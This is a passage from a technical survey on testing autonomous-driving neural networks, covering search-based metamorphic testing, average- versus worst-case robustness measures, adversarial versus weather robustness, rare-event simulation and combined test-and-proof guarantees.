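CoCoMEGA goes furthest towards making metamorphic testing a search for bad cases. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to InterFuser, the driving system with cameras and a laser scanner, in CARLA. CoCoMEGA scores each test case by the size of the violation. For one group of relations, the car should drive at least 20% slower after a change such as nightfall, rain or a pedestrian at the roadside. If the car drove at 8 m/s in the original scene, it may drive at no more than 6.4 m/s in the altered one, so 7 m/s is a violation of 0.6 m/s. The program matches corresponding moments of the two drives, because the car may brake earlier in one than in the other, and then averages the violation over the part of the drive where the change should matter.

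CoCoMEGA searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps high-scoring candidates, mixes their properties and changes some at random. It breeds two populations, one of original scenes and one of alterations, and tests them in pairs. Each scene or alteration gets the score of its best pairing with a member of the other population. An alteration that proved harmful in one scene can thus be tried in others. To keep the tests varied, the program discards candidates nearly identical to a better one.

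Yousefizadeh and colleagues gave each method 200 simulations and repeated every search ten times. The table shows how many of the five slow-down relations each method managed to violate, on average, at three levels of severity:

| Violation larger than | CoCoMEGA | Plain genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 40% | 22% |

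Random search was almost as good as CoCoMEGA at finding mild violations but far worse at finding severe ones. Counts of distinct violations follow the same pattern. At a severity of 1.0 and a moderate requirement for variety, CoCoMEGA found 3.8 per search, compared with 2.1 for random search and 1.8 for the plain genetic algorithm. When mild violations counted and the tests had to be very different from one another, random search and the plain genetic algorithm both found more than CoCoMEGA. So random search is reasonable for mapping where mild violations occur, but guided search is better for finding the most severe ones.

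The severe violations also seem to matter for safety. Three safety engineers watched the 50 worst cases and rated how strongly they agreed that each involved a safety risk. Their ratings averaged 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5. They did not rate any of the random search's violations for comparison.

CoCoMagic, a later tool from the same team, compares two versions of a driving system. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) retrained InterFuser on additional simulated drives and searched for tests on which the old and new versions violated a relation to very different degrees. In one test, rain began and a pedestrian stood on the crossing ahead. The original version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained one hardly slowed and passed close to the pedestrian.

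With 500 tests per search, the average difference between the versions was 1.55 for CoCoMagic, 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for a plain genetic algorithm. These averages exclude differences below 0.25, which the team attributed to chance. The plain genetic algorithm again did no better than random search, so guiding a search with a score does not guarantee that it will find worse failures.

The same simulated test can give different results when repeated, so a search for the maximum will favour tests that scored high by chance. CoCoMagic therefore runs a test two more times if the violation in its first run exceeds 0.2, and uses the median of the three results.

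The worst cases may also be far from ordinary driving. To limit this, Yousefizadeh and colleagues collected about 800 scenes from InterFuser's earlier simulated drives. They lowered the score of any test that differed too much from all of these scenes, and they could also start the search from the recorded scenes instead of random ones. Using both measures had a price:

| Search | Distance from recorded scenes | Average difference between versions |
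|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.94 | 1.41 |
| Penalty only | 2.73 | 1.35 |
| Recorded starting scenes only | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| Both | 1.55 | 0.91 |

With both measures, the search also found 34% fewer distinct cases. Starting from recorded scenes accounted for most of the gain in realism, and its effect on severity was small enough to be due to chance. The recorded scenes also came from a simulator, so the tests are more accurately described as close to earlier tests than as realistic, the team's term.

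Neither tool estimates the worst-case failure rate. Both choose the scenes as well as the alterations, so they may spend most of their tests on a few promising scenes and barely test others. They show how large a violation can get in at least one scene. To estimate the share of seeds with at least one failure, a tester would have to run a separate search on each seed in a fixed, representative set.

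### Measures between the average and the worst case

A worst-case rate counts a seed as a failure even if only one alteration in a billion is harmful, while an average can hide seeds that fail often. Two groups have proposed intermediate measures, both for image classifiers.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) allows failures on a small share ρ of each seed's alterations. A seed fails if its failure probability pₓ is greater than ρ, and the measure is the share of seeds that fail. With ρ = 1%, network A fails on all seeds and network B on 2% of them. With ρ = 5%, network A fails on none, because its pₓ is never above 5%, and network B still fails on 2%.

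They tested networks on small photographs, changing each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows error rates for networks trained on unaltered photographs, on photographs altered by a gradient attack (adversarial training), and with the team's own method, which concentrates on the worst share ρ of random changes. The last column gives the error rate under a gradient attack, which is a lower limit on the worst-case rate.

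| Training | Average | pₓ above 10% | pₓ above 5% | pₓ above 1% | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 8.7% | 13.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% | 98.8% |
| Adversarial training | 15.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 6.2% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 11.5% | 99.3% |

A ranking by average failure rate can be the exact reverse of a ranking by worst case. The network with the lowest average failure rate has the highest rate under attack, while the adversarially trained network has the highest average but by far the lowest rate under attack. The network trained on unaltered pictures resembles network A with a tiny failure probability. For about 78% of the pictures, at most 1% of random changes cause an error, but the attack still found a harmful change. The adversarially trained network is a little more like network B, since almost all of its average error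 comes from the 15.6% of pictures that it misclassifies even without a change.

Their theory helps to explain why harmful changes are so rare yet exist for nearly every picture. They analyse a linear classifier, for which only one direction of change matters, and an attacker moves the picture in exactly that direction. A random change of the same maximum size spreads over all directions. In a picture with 30,000 colour values, 99% of random changes move it less than about 1.3% as far in the direction that matters. With three parameters, such as sun height, fog and time of day, 1% of random changes go at least 88% as far. The difference between average and worst case should therefore be much larger for pixels than for a few scene parameters. Real networks are not linear, so these percentages are only a guide.

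Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes shouldn't dominate how a network is trained or judged. This is reasonable for weather, which nobody selects to cause a crash, but it gives no protection against an attacker, who will look for the changes that the measure ignores. A ρ of 1% would be very lenient for a car, since it accepts failure in 1% of lighting conditions at every bend, but a smaller ρ takes more tests to check. With 100 draws and a limit of one failure, a seed with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass 40% of the time.

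The other measure takes account of how large an error is. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, start from a loss, a number that grows with the error. For each seed they calculate

(E[lossᑫ])^(1/q),

where E is the average over random alterations, and then average the result over all seeds. With q = 1 this is the ordinary mean loss. A larger q gives the biggest losses more weight, and as q goes to infinity the result approaches the maximum. Suppose that an alteration moves the steering by 0.1 degrees in 98% of cases and by 10 degrees in the other 2%. The measure is 0.3 degrees for q = 1, 1.4 for q = 2, 6.8 for q = 10 and 9.6 for q = 100.

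For large q, nearly the whole result comes from a few alterations that random draws may never include. Rice and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary random alterations and gradually shift towards drawing those with a high loss, using gradients where they are available. The geometric mean of the losses along the way gives the estimate. They compared this method with plain random draws on a network that classifies small photographs, once with changes to individual pixels and once with flips, rotations, scaling and cropping:

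| Estimate of the loss | Pixel changes | Flips, rotations, scaling and cropping |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss (q = 1), random draws | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| q = 1,000, random draws | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| q = 1,000, Rice and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Largest loss found | 18.1 | 5.6 |

Five hundred random draws reached only 7% of the largest known loss for pixel changes, but 69% for the flips and rotations, which need only a few parameters. This fits the linear analysis and suggests that random draws are a reasonable way to approach the worst case for a few scene parameters but a very poor one for pixels.

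It is hard to choose q. Robey and colleagues objected that q has no clear relationship to how robust a network is, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection. For steering, ρ is easier to explain because it is the share of conditions in which the tester accepts a failure. The measure with q is more informative if a 10-degree error is much worse than a 1-degree error, which is usually true on a road.

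### When a search finds nothing

CoCoMEGA, the plain genetic algorithm and random search found no violations of one group of relations, which required InterFuser's steering to stay within one degree when fog or rain was added. Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that InterFuser may handle changes of weather particularly well. Another possible explanation is that the score averages the excess over the relevant part of the drive, which for weather is the whole drive. If fog moved the steering by 5 degrees for 3 seconds of a 30-second drive and otherwise had no effect, the average change would be 0.5 degrees, and the program would report no violation.

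A search can also miss failures that its oracle would detect. The gradient search used by Engstrom and colleagues missed errors on about 60% of the small photographs.

Random tests without a failure do give evidence about the average failure rate. If a tester tries one random alteration on each of 1,000 seeds and sees no failure, the average rate is probably below 0.3%. The worst-case rate could still be 100%. If every seed failed on one alteration in 10,000, the tester would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure. To rule out failures, a tester has to either prove mathematically that no allowed alteration causes one or test every allowed alteration, which is possible only when there are fairly few.

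## What failure rates say about adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is the share of images for which no change within a set size causes an error. Calculating it exactly is impractical for most networks, and a gradient attack can miss errors that exist. Random tests are much easier to run. Their failure rates are a fairly good guide to adversarial robustness when the tests add random noise to individual pixels, but a poor one when they add fog or other weather. Training a network to resist attacks can even make it perform worse in fog.

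### From a noise failure rate to a distance

Consider a very simple steering network that multiplies each of the d colour values in an image by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w·x.

Each colour value lies between 0 and 1. If somebody adds a change δ to the image, the steering moves by w·δ, and the test counts a failure when it moves by more than the tolerance τ. The size of a change here means its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Among all changes of a given length, the one that moves the steering most alters each colour value in proportion to its weight. It reaches the tolerance at the length

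D = τ / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. No shorter change causes a failure, so D is the distance from the image to its nearest failure.

Now suppose that a tester adds Gaussian noise, an independent random number with standard deviation σ for each colour value. The steering then moves by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The share of noisy images on which it moves too far to the right is

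μ = Φ(−τ / (σ‖w‖)) = Φ(−D / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for D gives

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The tester can therefore calculate the distance to the nearest failure from random tests alone, without knowing the weights. The rate μ covers failures in one direction, so a tester who counts failures in both directions has to halve the total to get μ.

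Ghalan and colleagues derived a tolerance of 0.84 degrees from the width of the lane. If ‖w‖ is 4 degrees, the nearest failure is at a distance of 0.21. With σ = 0.1, 3.6% of noisy images fail, half to the right and half to the left. Doubling the tolerance doubles the distance but cuts the failure rate to 0.003%. A network can therefore have a failure rate near zero and be only slightly harder to attack.

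*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the same formula to image classifiers. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The noise typically has length σ√d, where d is the number of colour values in the image. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, so its noisy copies typically lie about 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the nearest error.

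The gap widens with the size of the image. DAVE-2 takes a colour image of 200 by 66 pixels, which has 39,600 values. Noise with σ = 0.1 then has a length of 19.9, while a one-sided failure rate of 1% puts the nearest failure at a distance of 0.23. If all the weights are equally large, this failure requires changing each colour value by only 0.3 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which is too little to store in an ordinary image file. A change of one level would move the steering by more than three times the tolerance. With a failure rate of one in a million, the nearest failure would still be only 0.48 away.

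### How closely trained networks follow the formula

A trained network may behave like a weighted sum for small changes to its input. To test this, Ford and colleagues looked for the noise level at which a classifier got 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong, then used a gradient attack to find the error nearest the original image. They repeated this for networks trained normally, on noisy images and adversarially. The medians for most batches of 50 images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. The attack covered only distances up to 1, so the comparison leaves out any errors beyond that.

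For individual images, the distance to an error can differ greatly from the distance predicted from the failure rate. For one small photograph, Ford and colleagues predicted an error at a distance of 0.081 and found one at 0.159. (Their stated error rate of 0.21% would actually give 0.115, while a rate of 2.1% would give 0.081.) For a photograph of a panda, they predicted that the network would mistake it for a miniature poodle at 0.246, and an attack caused this mistake at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong answer succeeded at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance.

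One network for handwritten digits was an exception to this pattern. Adversarial training had made it more resistant to small changes, but it was 78% accurate in strong noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn each pixel pure black or white, a highly nonlinear operation that cancels small changes.

For a steering network, a tester with access to the weights can use the gradient to estimate the distance without sampling noise, as D ≈ τ / ‖∇f(x)‖, where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the steering with respect to the colour values. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) developed estimates of this kind for classifiers, to predict how often noise would change the answer. Random sampling needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image to converge. The paper's gradient estimate is exact for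 linear networks, and its error grows with the strength of the noise and the curvature of the network. It also works for non-Gaussian noise if the noise in different pixels is independent and no small group of pixels dominates the result.

The distance has to be calculated separately for each seed image. In the earlier example, putting network B's average failure rate into the formula would give every seed the same distance, even though only 2% of the seeds ever fail.

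### What the isoperimetric inequality guarantees

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from geometry, gives a similar result without assuming that the network is linear. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies are errors, and μ is less than half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, for any network. For steering, an "error" can mean any image on which the angle differs from the seed's angle by more than the tolerance.

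The theorem does not limit how far the original image can be from its nearest error. A network could be right on every image within 5.71 of a small photograph and wrong on every image beyond that. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies fall outside this sphere. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the original is 5.71 away. Real networks don't behave like this, as the experiments with gradient attacks show.

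The failure rate in noise also sets only an upper limit on the distance from noisy copies to the nearest error. The errors could be spread so thinly that nearly every copy has one much closer than 0.23, so a low failure rate never proves that a network is robust. But when Ford and colleagues measured these distances for five classifiers with a gradient attack, they found them close to the limit. Such networks can't become much more resistant to small changes in noisy images unless they also make fewer errors in noise.

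### Attacks with only a few patterns

An attacker who can change every pixel freely is an extreme case. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered an attacker who can only add and subtract m random patterns, in any proportions. The nearest error this attacker can reach is about √(d/m) times as far away as the nearest error overall, where d is the input dimension.

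The linear network shows why. Moving the steering efficiently means changing the image in the direction of w. A random set of m patterns contains only part of that direction, with a length of about √(m/d) times the whole. The attacker therefore needs a change √(d/m) times as long to reach the same steering error. For the 39,600 colour values of a 200 by 66 image, the factors are:

| Random patterns available | Distance to the nearest failure, relative to D |
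|---|---|
| 1 | about 199 |
| 3 | about 115 |
| 100 | about 20 |
| 396 (1% of all directions) | about 10 |
| 39,600 | 1 |

An attacker limited to 1% of the directions thus needs a change only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. For a single pattern, the factor of 199 is only a rough estimate. In the linear case, the true factor lies between about 100 and 3,200 nine times out of ten, and it can be that large because some patterns hardly affect the steering. Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to nonlinear networks, but only if the boundary between right and wrong answers is nearly flat. The boundary must be flatter when the attacker has fewer patterns to use.

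### Why fog and brightness don't fit

The factor √(d/m) might seem to connect weather tests with pixel attacks, since brightness has one setting and fog only a few. Suppose brightening adds the same number a to every colour value, a change of length a√d, or 199a. If brightening acted like one random pattern, the nearest failure would be about 199D away, so a would be about D. With D = 0.23, the network would fail once the image was about 59 levels brighter on the 0 to 255 scale.

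The real answer could be almost anything, because brightening is not a random pattern. If all the weights are equal, brightening is the most harmful direction, and a change of 0.3 levels is enough. Brightening never moves the steering if the weights add up to zero, even when the network is easy to attack pixel by pixel. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) built in this immunity in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* by rescaling every camera image to the same mean and spread before passing it to their driving networks. Uniform changes in brightness or contrast then have no effect until some pixels reach pure black or white.

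Weather changes are also far too large for the linear approximation. Fog that changes each colour value by 0.2 moves the image a distance of about 40, more than 170 times the distance of 0.23. Over such a distance the steering may shift one way and then back, as it did for the network of Ghalan and colleagues that reacted more strongly to a 60% blend of low sun than to the full effect.

Udacity's recordings contain sun and shade, so a network whose steering changed with the light would make larger errors in training, and its weights would adjust to reduce them. Almost nothing in the recordings would similarly correct a response to independent noise in each pixel. A network can therefore steer steadily as the light changes and still be very sensitive to noise. It can also tolerate noise but be sensitive to weather that was missing from the recordings.

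### Adversarial training in noise, fog and low contrast

If weather tests measured the same weakness as pixel attacks, adversarial training should help with both. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared networks that classify small photographs after four kinds of training. The last, AutoAugment, uses a varied mixture of image alterations, from which they had removed changes in brightness and contrast. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five strengths of each alteration:

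| Images | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Blur, as through frosted glass | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Snow | 85% | 88% | 83% | 89% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy in noise by 15 percentage points and lowered it in fog by 17. Only part of the loss in fog comes from the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on unaltered images. Relative to those images, fog lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 6 points and the adversarially trained network's by 15. In the densest fog, Ford and colleagues measured 77% accuracy for an ordinary network and 44% for an adversarially trained one.

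The result for low contrast is less certain. By the same comparison, the ordinary network lost 14 points and the adversarially trained one only 10. The ordinary network that Ford and colleagues tested scored much higher in low contrast, at 92%, while their adversarially trained network again scored 77%. Whether adversarial training seems to harm performance in low contrast depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The loss in fog was nearly the same in both papers.

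Yin and colleagues explain these results by splitting images into frequencies. High frequencies are fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are broad, gradual differences, such as a bright sky above a dark road. Independent noise affects much of the fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly change the broad differences. Adversarial training and training on noise both make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad differences. When the team added noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the network with ordinary training made less than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained network or the one trained on noise.

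Training on noise with the same frequencies as fog lowered accuracy in the densest fog from 74% to 46%, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. Real fog keeps the shapes in a picture and weakens them together, whereas this noise adds random blotches. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad differences, which contain most of the picture.

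The later paper *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) fits this account. It reports that networks limited to low frequencies did best on blurred images, while handling weather effects required sensitivity to a broad range of frequencies.

Average accuracy over many kinds of image alteration can also improve while adversarial robustness declines. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed how strongly individual neurons specialised in one class of object. Reducing this specialisation raised average accuracy over 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage from 13.5% to 17%, but made the network easier to attack. Increasing it made the network harder to attack, while accuracy on the damaged images stayed the same or fell.

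### Steering networks tested on both

The classifier results may not carry over to steering, since a lane marking is both a sharp edge and a broad bright stripe. The most direct comparison for steering comes from Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022), in *AutoJoin*. They trained the same NVIDIA design in seven ways on recordings from Audi and tested it on weather, blur and compression that were absent from training, and on images altered by gradient attacks. Their accuracy score is the share of images with a steering error below a limit, averaged over six limits from 1.5 to 75 degrees. The last column shows the strongest setting of an attack in many small steps:

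| Training | Unaltered | New weather, blur and compression | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.4% | 51.1% |
| AdvBN | 76.6% | 70.6% | 72.9% |
| AugMix | 78.0% | 71.5% | 66.4% |
| AugMax | 77.2% | 72.7% | 73.9% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 80.5% | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| MaxUp | 78.9% | 76.8% | 76.7% |
| AutoJoin | 84.7% | 80.3% | 81.1% |

The weather test and the attack rank the networks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Some networks steer better on every image, but that doesn't fully explain the agreement, since ranking the networks by how much accuracy they lose still gives a correlation of 0.89. On this evidence alone, a weather test would look like an excellent substitute for an attack.

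The attack was weak, however. Villarreal and colleagues calculated the altered images once, from the gradients of the ordinarily trained network, and tested all the other networks on the same images. For those other networks, the images were closer to a fixed pattern of noise than to a worst case, because the attack was not based on their own weights. AutoJoin, which ranked first, trains on random changes in colour, noise, blur and distortion while learning to restore the clean picture. It outperformed AdvBN and AugMax even though they use attacks in training and it does not, which is another reason to doubt that the test measured worst cases.

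Images altered to fool one steering network can fail almost completely against another. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, attacked Epoch, DAVE-2 and an adapted VGG16 image classifier on Udacity images, counting a success when the steering moved by more than 7.5 degrees. Four of their five attacks succeeded on about 98% of images when they used the network's own weights. When the researchers tested images altered for one network on another, the average success rate was about 4%.

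The fifth attack, which takes five small steps along the gradient, succeeded on 59% of images with Epoch, 32% with DAVE-2 and 16% with VGG16. The other four attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of VGG16's images, so a tester who ran only the fifth would overestimate that network's robustness. At least one of those four could change each colour value by up to 0.3, a large change, so the high rates don't show that tiny changes are enough.

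Deng and colleagues also retrained the networks with attacked images. This lowered the success rate of the small-step attack, for example from 59% to 39% on the Epoch network, but the other four attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time or more. They apparently prepared the attacked images in advance, whereas standard adversarial training calculates new attacks as the weights change. They did not test weather.

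Lechner and colleagues trained networks with the standard method and tested them in a driving simulator. The networks learned from summer and winter recordings, and each then drove 100 times in each of four conditions, which were summer, winter, autumn and night. The attacks during training could change each colour value by up to a set limit, which ranged from 0 (no attack) to 8 levels out of 255. Most networks trained without attacks completed all 200 summer and winter drives without leaving the road. No network trained with the larger attacks drove safely even in those seasons, although a larger network and a vision transformer did better than the basic design.

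Adversarial training also caused many more crashes at night and especially in autumn, and ordinarily trained networks drove best in all four conditions. The extra crashes show that resistance to pixel attacks did not carry over to a change of season, but they don't prove a special weakness to new light or foliage, because the adversarially trained networks already drove worse in familiar seasons.

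A larger driving system gave the opposite result. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that its form of adversarial training lowered the average error under contrast changes, frost, snow, spatter and two kinds of noise. The test did not include fog, where Yin and colleagues found the clearest harm, and it measured errors rather than crashes. The two studies also used different networks and training methods, so it remains unclear when adversarial training helps a driving network in bad weather.

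### Which rates can serve as a proxy

A metamorphic failure rate is a useful proxy for resistance to small pixel changes only if the alteration explores the same directions as an attacker would:

| Alteration behind the failure rate | Value as a proxy |
|---|---|
| Independent pixel noise, measured for each seed | Good, if real attacks on a sample of seeds confirm the distances |
| Independent pixel noise, averaged over seeds | Rough, for comparing similar networks |
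| Blur or compression | Weak, since varied training improves these without any attacks |
| Brightness, contrast, fog, rain or snow | None without separate evidence for the network in question |

By this standard, Rambo's thousands of fog errors in DeepTest are no evidence that Rambo is easier to attack than Chauffeur.

The noise must also be strong enough to reveal how easily an attack would succeed. Robey and colleagues gave their random noise the same limit as their attack, 8 levels out of 255, and this was too weak. If the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1, noise that weak reaches it less than once in ten million tries, while an attacker with the same limit can go 17 times that distance. Ford and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting the noise for each image until 1% of the noisy copies failed.

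Finally, a tester should measure the noise failure rate on single images and not from laps, because a network can drive perfectly through noise and still be easy to attack. In the earlier example, noise moved the steering by more than 0.84 degrees on 3.6% of images. If the noise changes with every frame, the errors largely cancel. At five frames a second, the car of Ghalan and colleagues would typically drift about 12 cm of its 67 cm margin in 1.85 seconds, even without correcting itself. An attacker who adds a change of length 0.21 to every frame can push the steering the same way each time and use up the whole margin.

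Weather tests are still worth running for their own sake, and a tester can search for the worst fog directly instead of inferring it from a pixel attack. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) describes an image translation network that turns clear road images into foggy ones, trained with an extra term that favors fog that changes the predicted steering angle. This amounts to a worst-case search within fog-like images. The failures it finds are evidence against a steering network's robustness to fog, however well that network resists changes to single pixels.

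## Estimating rare failures and proving bounds

Random tests in fog may turn up no failures, and a search for the worst fog may miss one. A tester can still use two methods to assess the whole range of conditions. Rare-event simulation estimates how likely a failure is, even if ordinary random tests would almost never produce one, but the estimate depends on how common the tester assumes each condition to be. Bound propagation calculates limits that the steering can't exceed at any setting in the range. These limits don't depend on that assumption, but they may be too wide to be useful.

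### Multi-level splitting

To estimate a failure probability p with a typical relative error of ε, a tester needs about 1/(pε²) random tests. For one failure in 100,000 and an error of 10%, that is ten million tests. Multi-level splitting reduces the number by breaking a rare failure into a chain of steps, each fairly common. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted this older statistical method to neural networks. It needs a distribution of inputs and a score that rises as the network gets closer to failure. In their main experiment it worked like this:

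1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and score them.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the scores reach, and discard the other inputs.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy in 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the level reaches the score that counts as a failure.

If L₁, L₂ and so on are the levels and F is the failure score, the probability of a failure is

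The probability that the score reaches F is a product of conditional probabilities over increasing levels L₁, L₂, and so on: P(score ≥ F) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ F, given ≥ the last level).

Suppose the tolerance is 0.84 degrees and a random alteration moves the steering by at least 0.3 degrees in 10% of cases. Of those cases, 10% reach 0.5 degrees, 10% of those reach 0.65, 10% of those reach 0.77, and 30% of the last group reach 0.84. The failure probability is then 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. A set of 10,000 plain random tests would find no failures about three times out of four.

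If no failure is possible, the level never reaches F. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. This zero means that failures are estimated to be too rare to matter, but it doesn't prove that they are impossible.

One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods could determine whether the network satisfied each of 500 stated properties, and they showed that it could violate 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, while ten billion plain random samples missed eight. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for the plain samples. This comparison overstates splitting's speed advantage, because the common violations would have needed far fewer than ten billion samples.

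The moves in step 4 take most of the time. With 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps, each level requires ten million runs of the network. This is practical for single images, and Webb and colleagues used a smaller version on an image classifier with about two million weights. It is impractical for closed-loop tests, because ten million drives of 30 seconds would take more than nine years on one simulator.

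### Importance sampling for driving

Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, and gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. If a condition x has real probability p(x) and the tester draws it with probability q(x), a failure in that condition counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure.

Suppose that low sun occurs in 1% of drives, but a tester simulates 1,000 drives and includes it in 500 of them. The network fails in 200 of these 500 drives and in none of the others. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure probability is 200 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.4%.

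*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a simulated car among five others on a two-kilometre stretch of motorway in California. A drive counted as dangerous if the time to a collision ever fell below a threshold. Like VerifAI, it used the cross-entropy method to shift the sampling towards dangerous drives, but it kept the importance weights, so it could estimate the probability of a dangerous drive as well as list failures. The search varied about 500 numbers. Most were weights in a network that imitated human drivers, and the rest included the cars' starting positions and speeds. The search came to favour drives in which the other cars boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

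Depending on the threshold and the driving system, this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as plain sampling. For a system that steered from camera images and laser measurements, the factor reached 18. These are the estimates for that system, in dangerous drives per 100,000, with their standard errors. Each comes from 50,000 drives:

| Threshold | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
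|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| 0.23 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
| 0.24 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

At the three lower thresholds, importance sampling has much smaller standard errors, though it needed another 20,000 drives to find the altered distribution. But its estimates are lower in every row, and at 0.24 the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. Both methods estimate the same probability, so they should agree. The difference may be chance, or the altered distribution may produce too few of some kind of dangerous drive.

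Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, explain how missing a failure region distorts an estimate. Suppose an input follows a standard normal distribution and the network fails above 4 and below −4. The true failure probability is about 6.3 in 100,000. A tester who has found only the upper region might centre the sampling on 4. Almost no samples would fall below −4, and the estimate would settle at half the true value with a misleadingly small standard error. In less extreme cases, a sample occasionally lands in the missed region and gets a very large weight, which makes the estimate unreliable. Bai and colleagues avoid this by using exact optimisation to find the most likely failure in each region and sampling around all of them. Their guarantees require a normal distribution, or a mixture of normal distributions, and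 a piecewise linear network.

Even a perfect calculation depends on the assumed distribution. In the low-sun example, the failure probability doubles to 0.8% if low sun actually occurs in 2% of drives. O'Kelly and colleagues based their model of other drivers on recordings of motorway traffic, but they chose the distributions of starting positions themselves and did not vary the weather. To estimate the probability of a steering failure in fog, a tester would need to know how often each density of fog occurs on the relevant roads. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that the method can still find dangerous scenes when the distribution is wrong. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha later used the same approach to evaluate a complete commercial system, openpilot, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019).

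### Combining tests with proofs

A tester can run fewer simulations by proving that some conditions are safe and testing only the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this, built on the scenario language Scenic. The tool combines simulated tests, proofs verified by the proof checker Lean, and stated assumptions into one lower bound on the probability that a system meets its requirement.

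ScenicProver's main example is a car that brakes automatically when it gets too close to the car in front. It takes the median of three distance measurements, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser is accurate without rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three measurements are accurate, so the median is accurate too, however large the camera's error is. Both conditions hold in 35% of the scenes, and ScenicProver runs all its simulations on the other 65%. After eight hours, it guaranteed a success probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system without this argument, both with 99.8% confidence.

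In another example, a drone in wind, the proof covered 53% of the scenes and raised the limit from 99.61% to 99.81%. If no test failed, these limits correspond to roughly 1,770 and 3,630 tests. This is about the increase one would expect, since skipping about half of the simulations lets a tester cover twice as many scenes in the same time.

The guarantee depends on its assumptions. Vin and colleagues take the accuracy of the radar and laser as given, treat the separate pieces of evidence as independent, and leave open how well the simulator matches reality. A steering network has no manufacturer's guarantee in fog to start from. A proof about the network itself could provide the missing guarantee, and Vin and colleagues name such analysis as future work.

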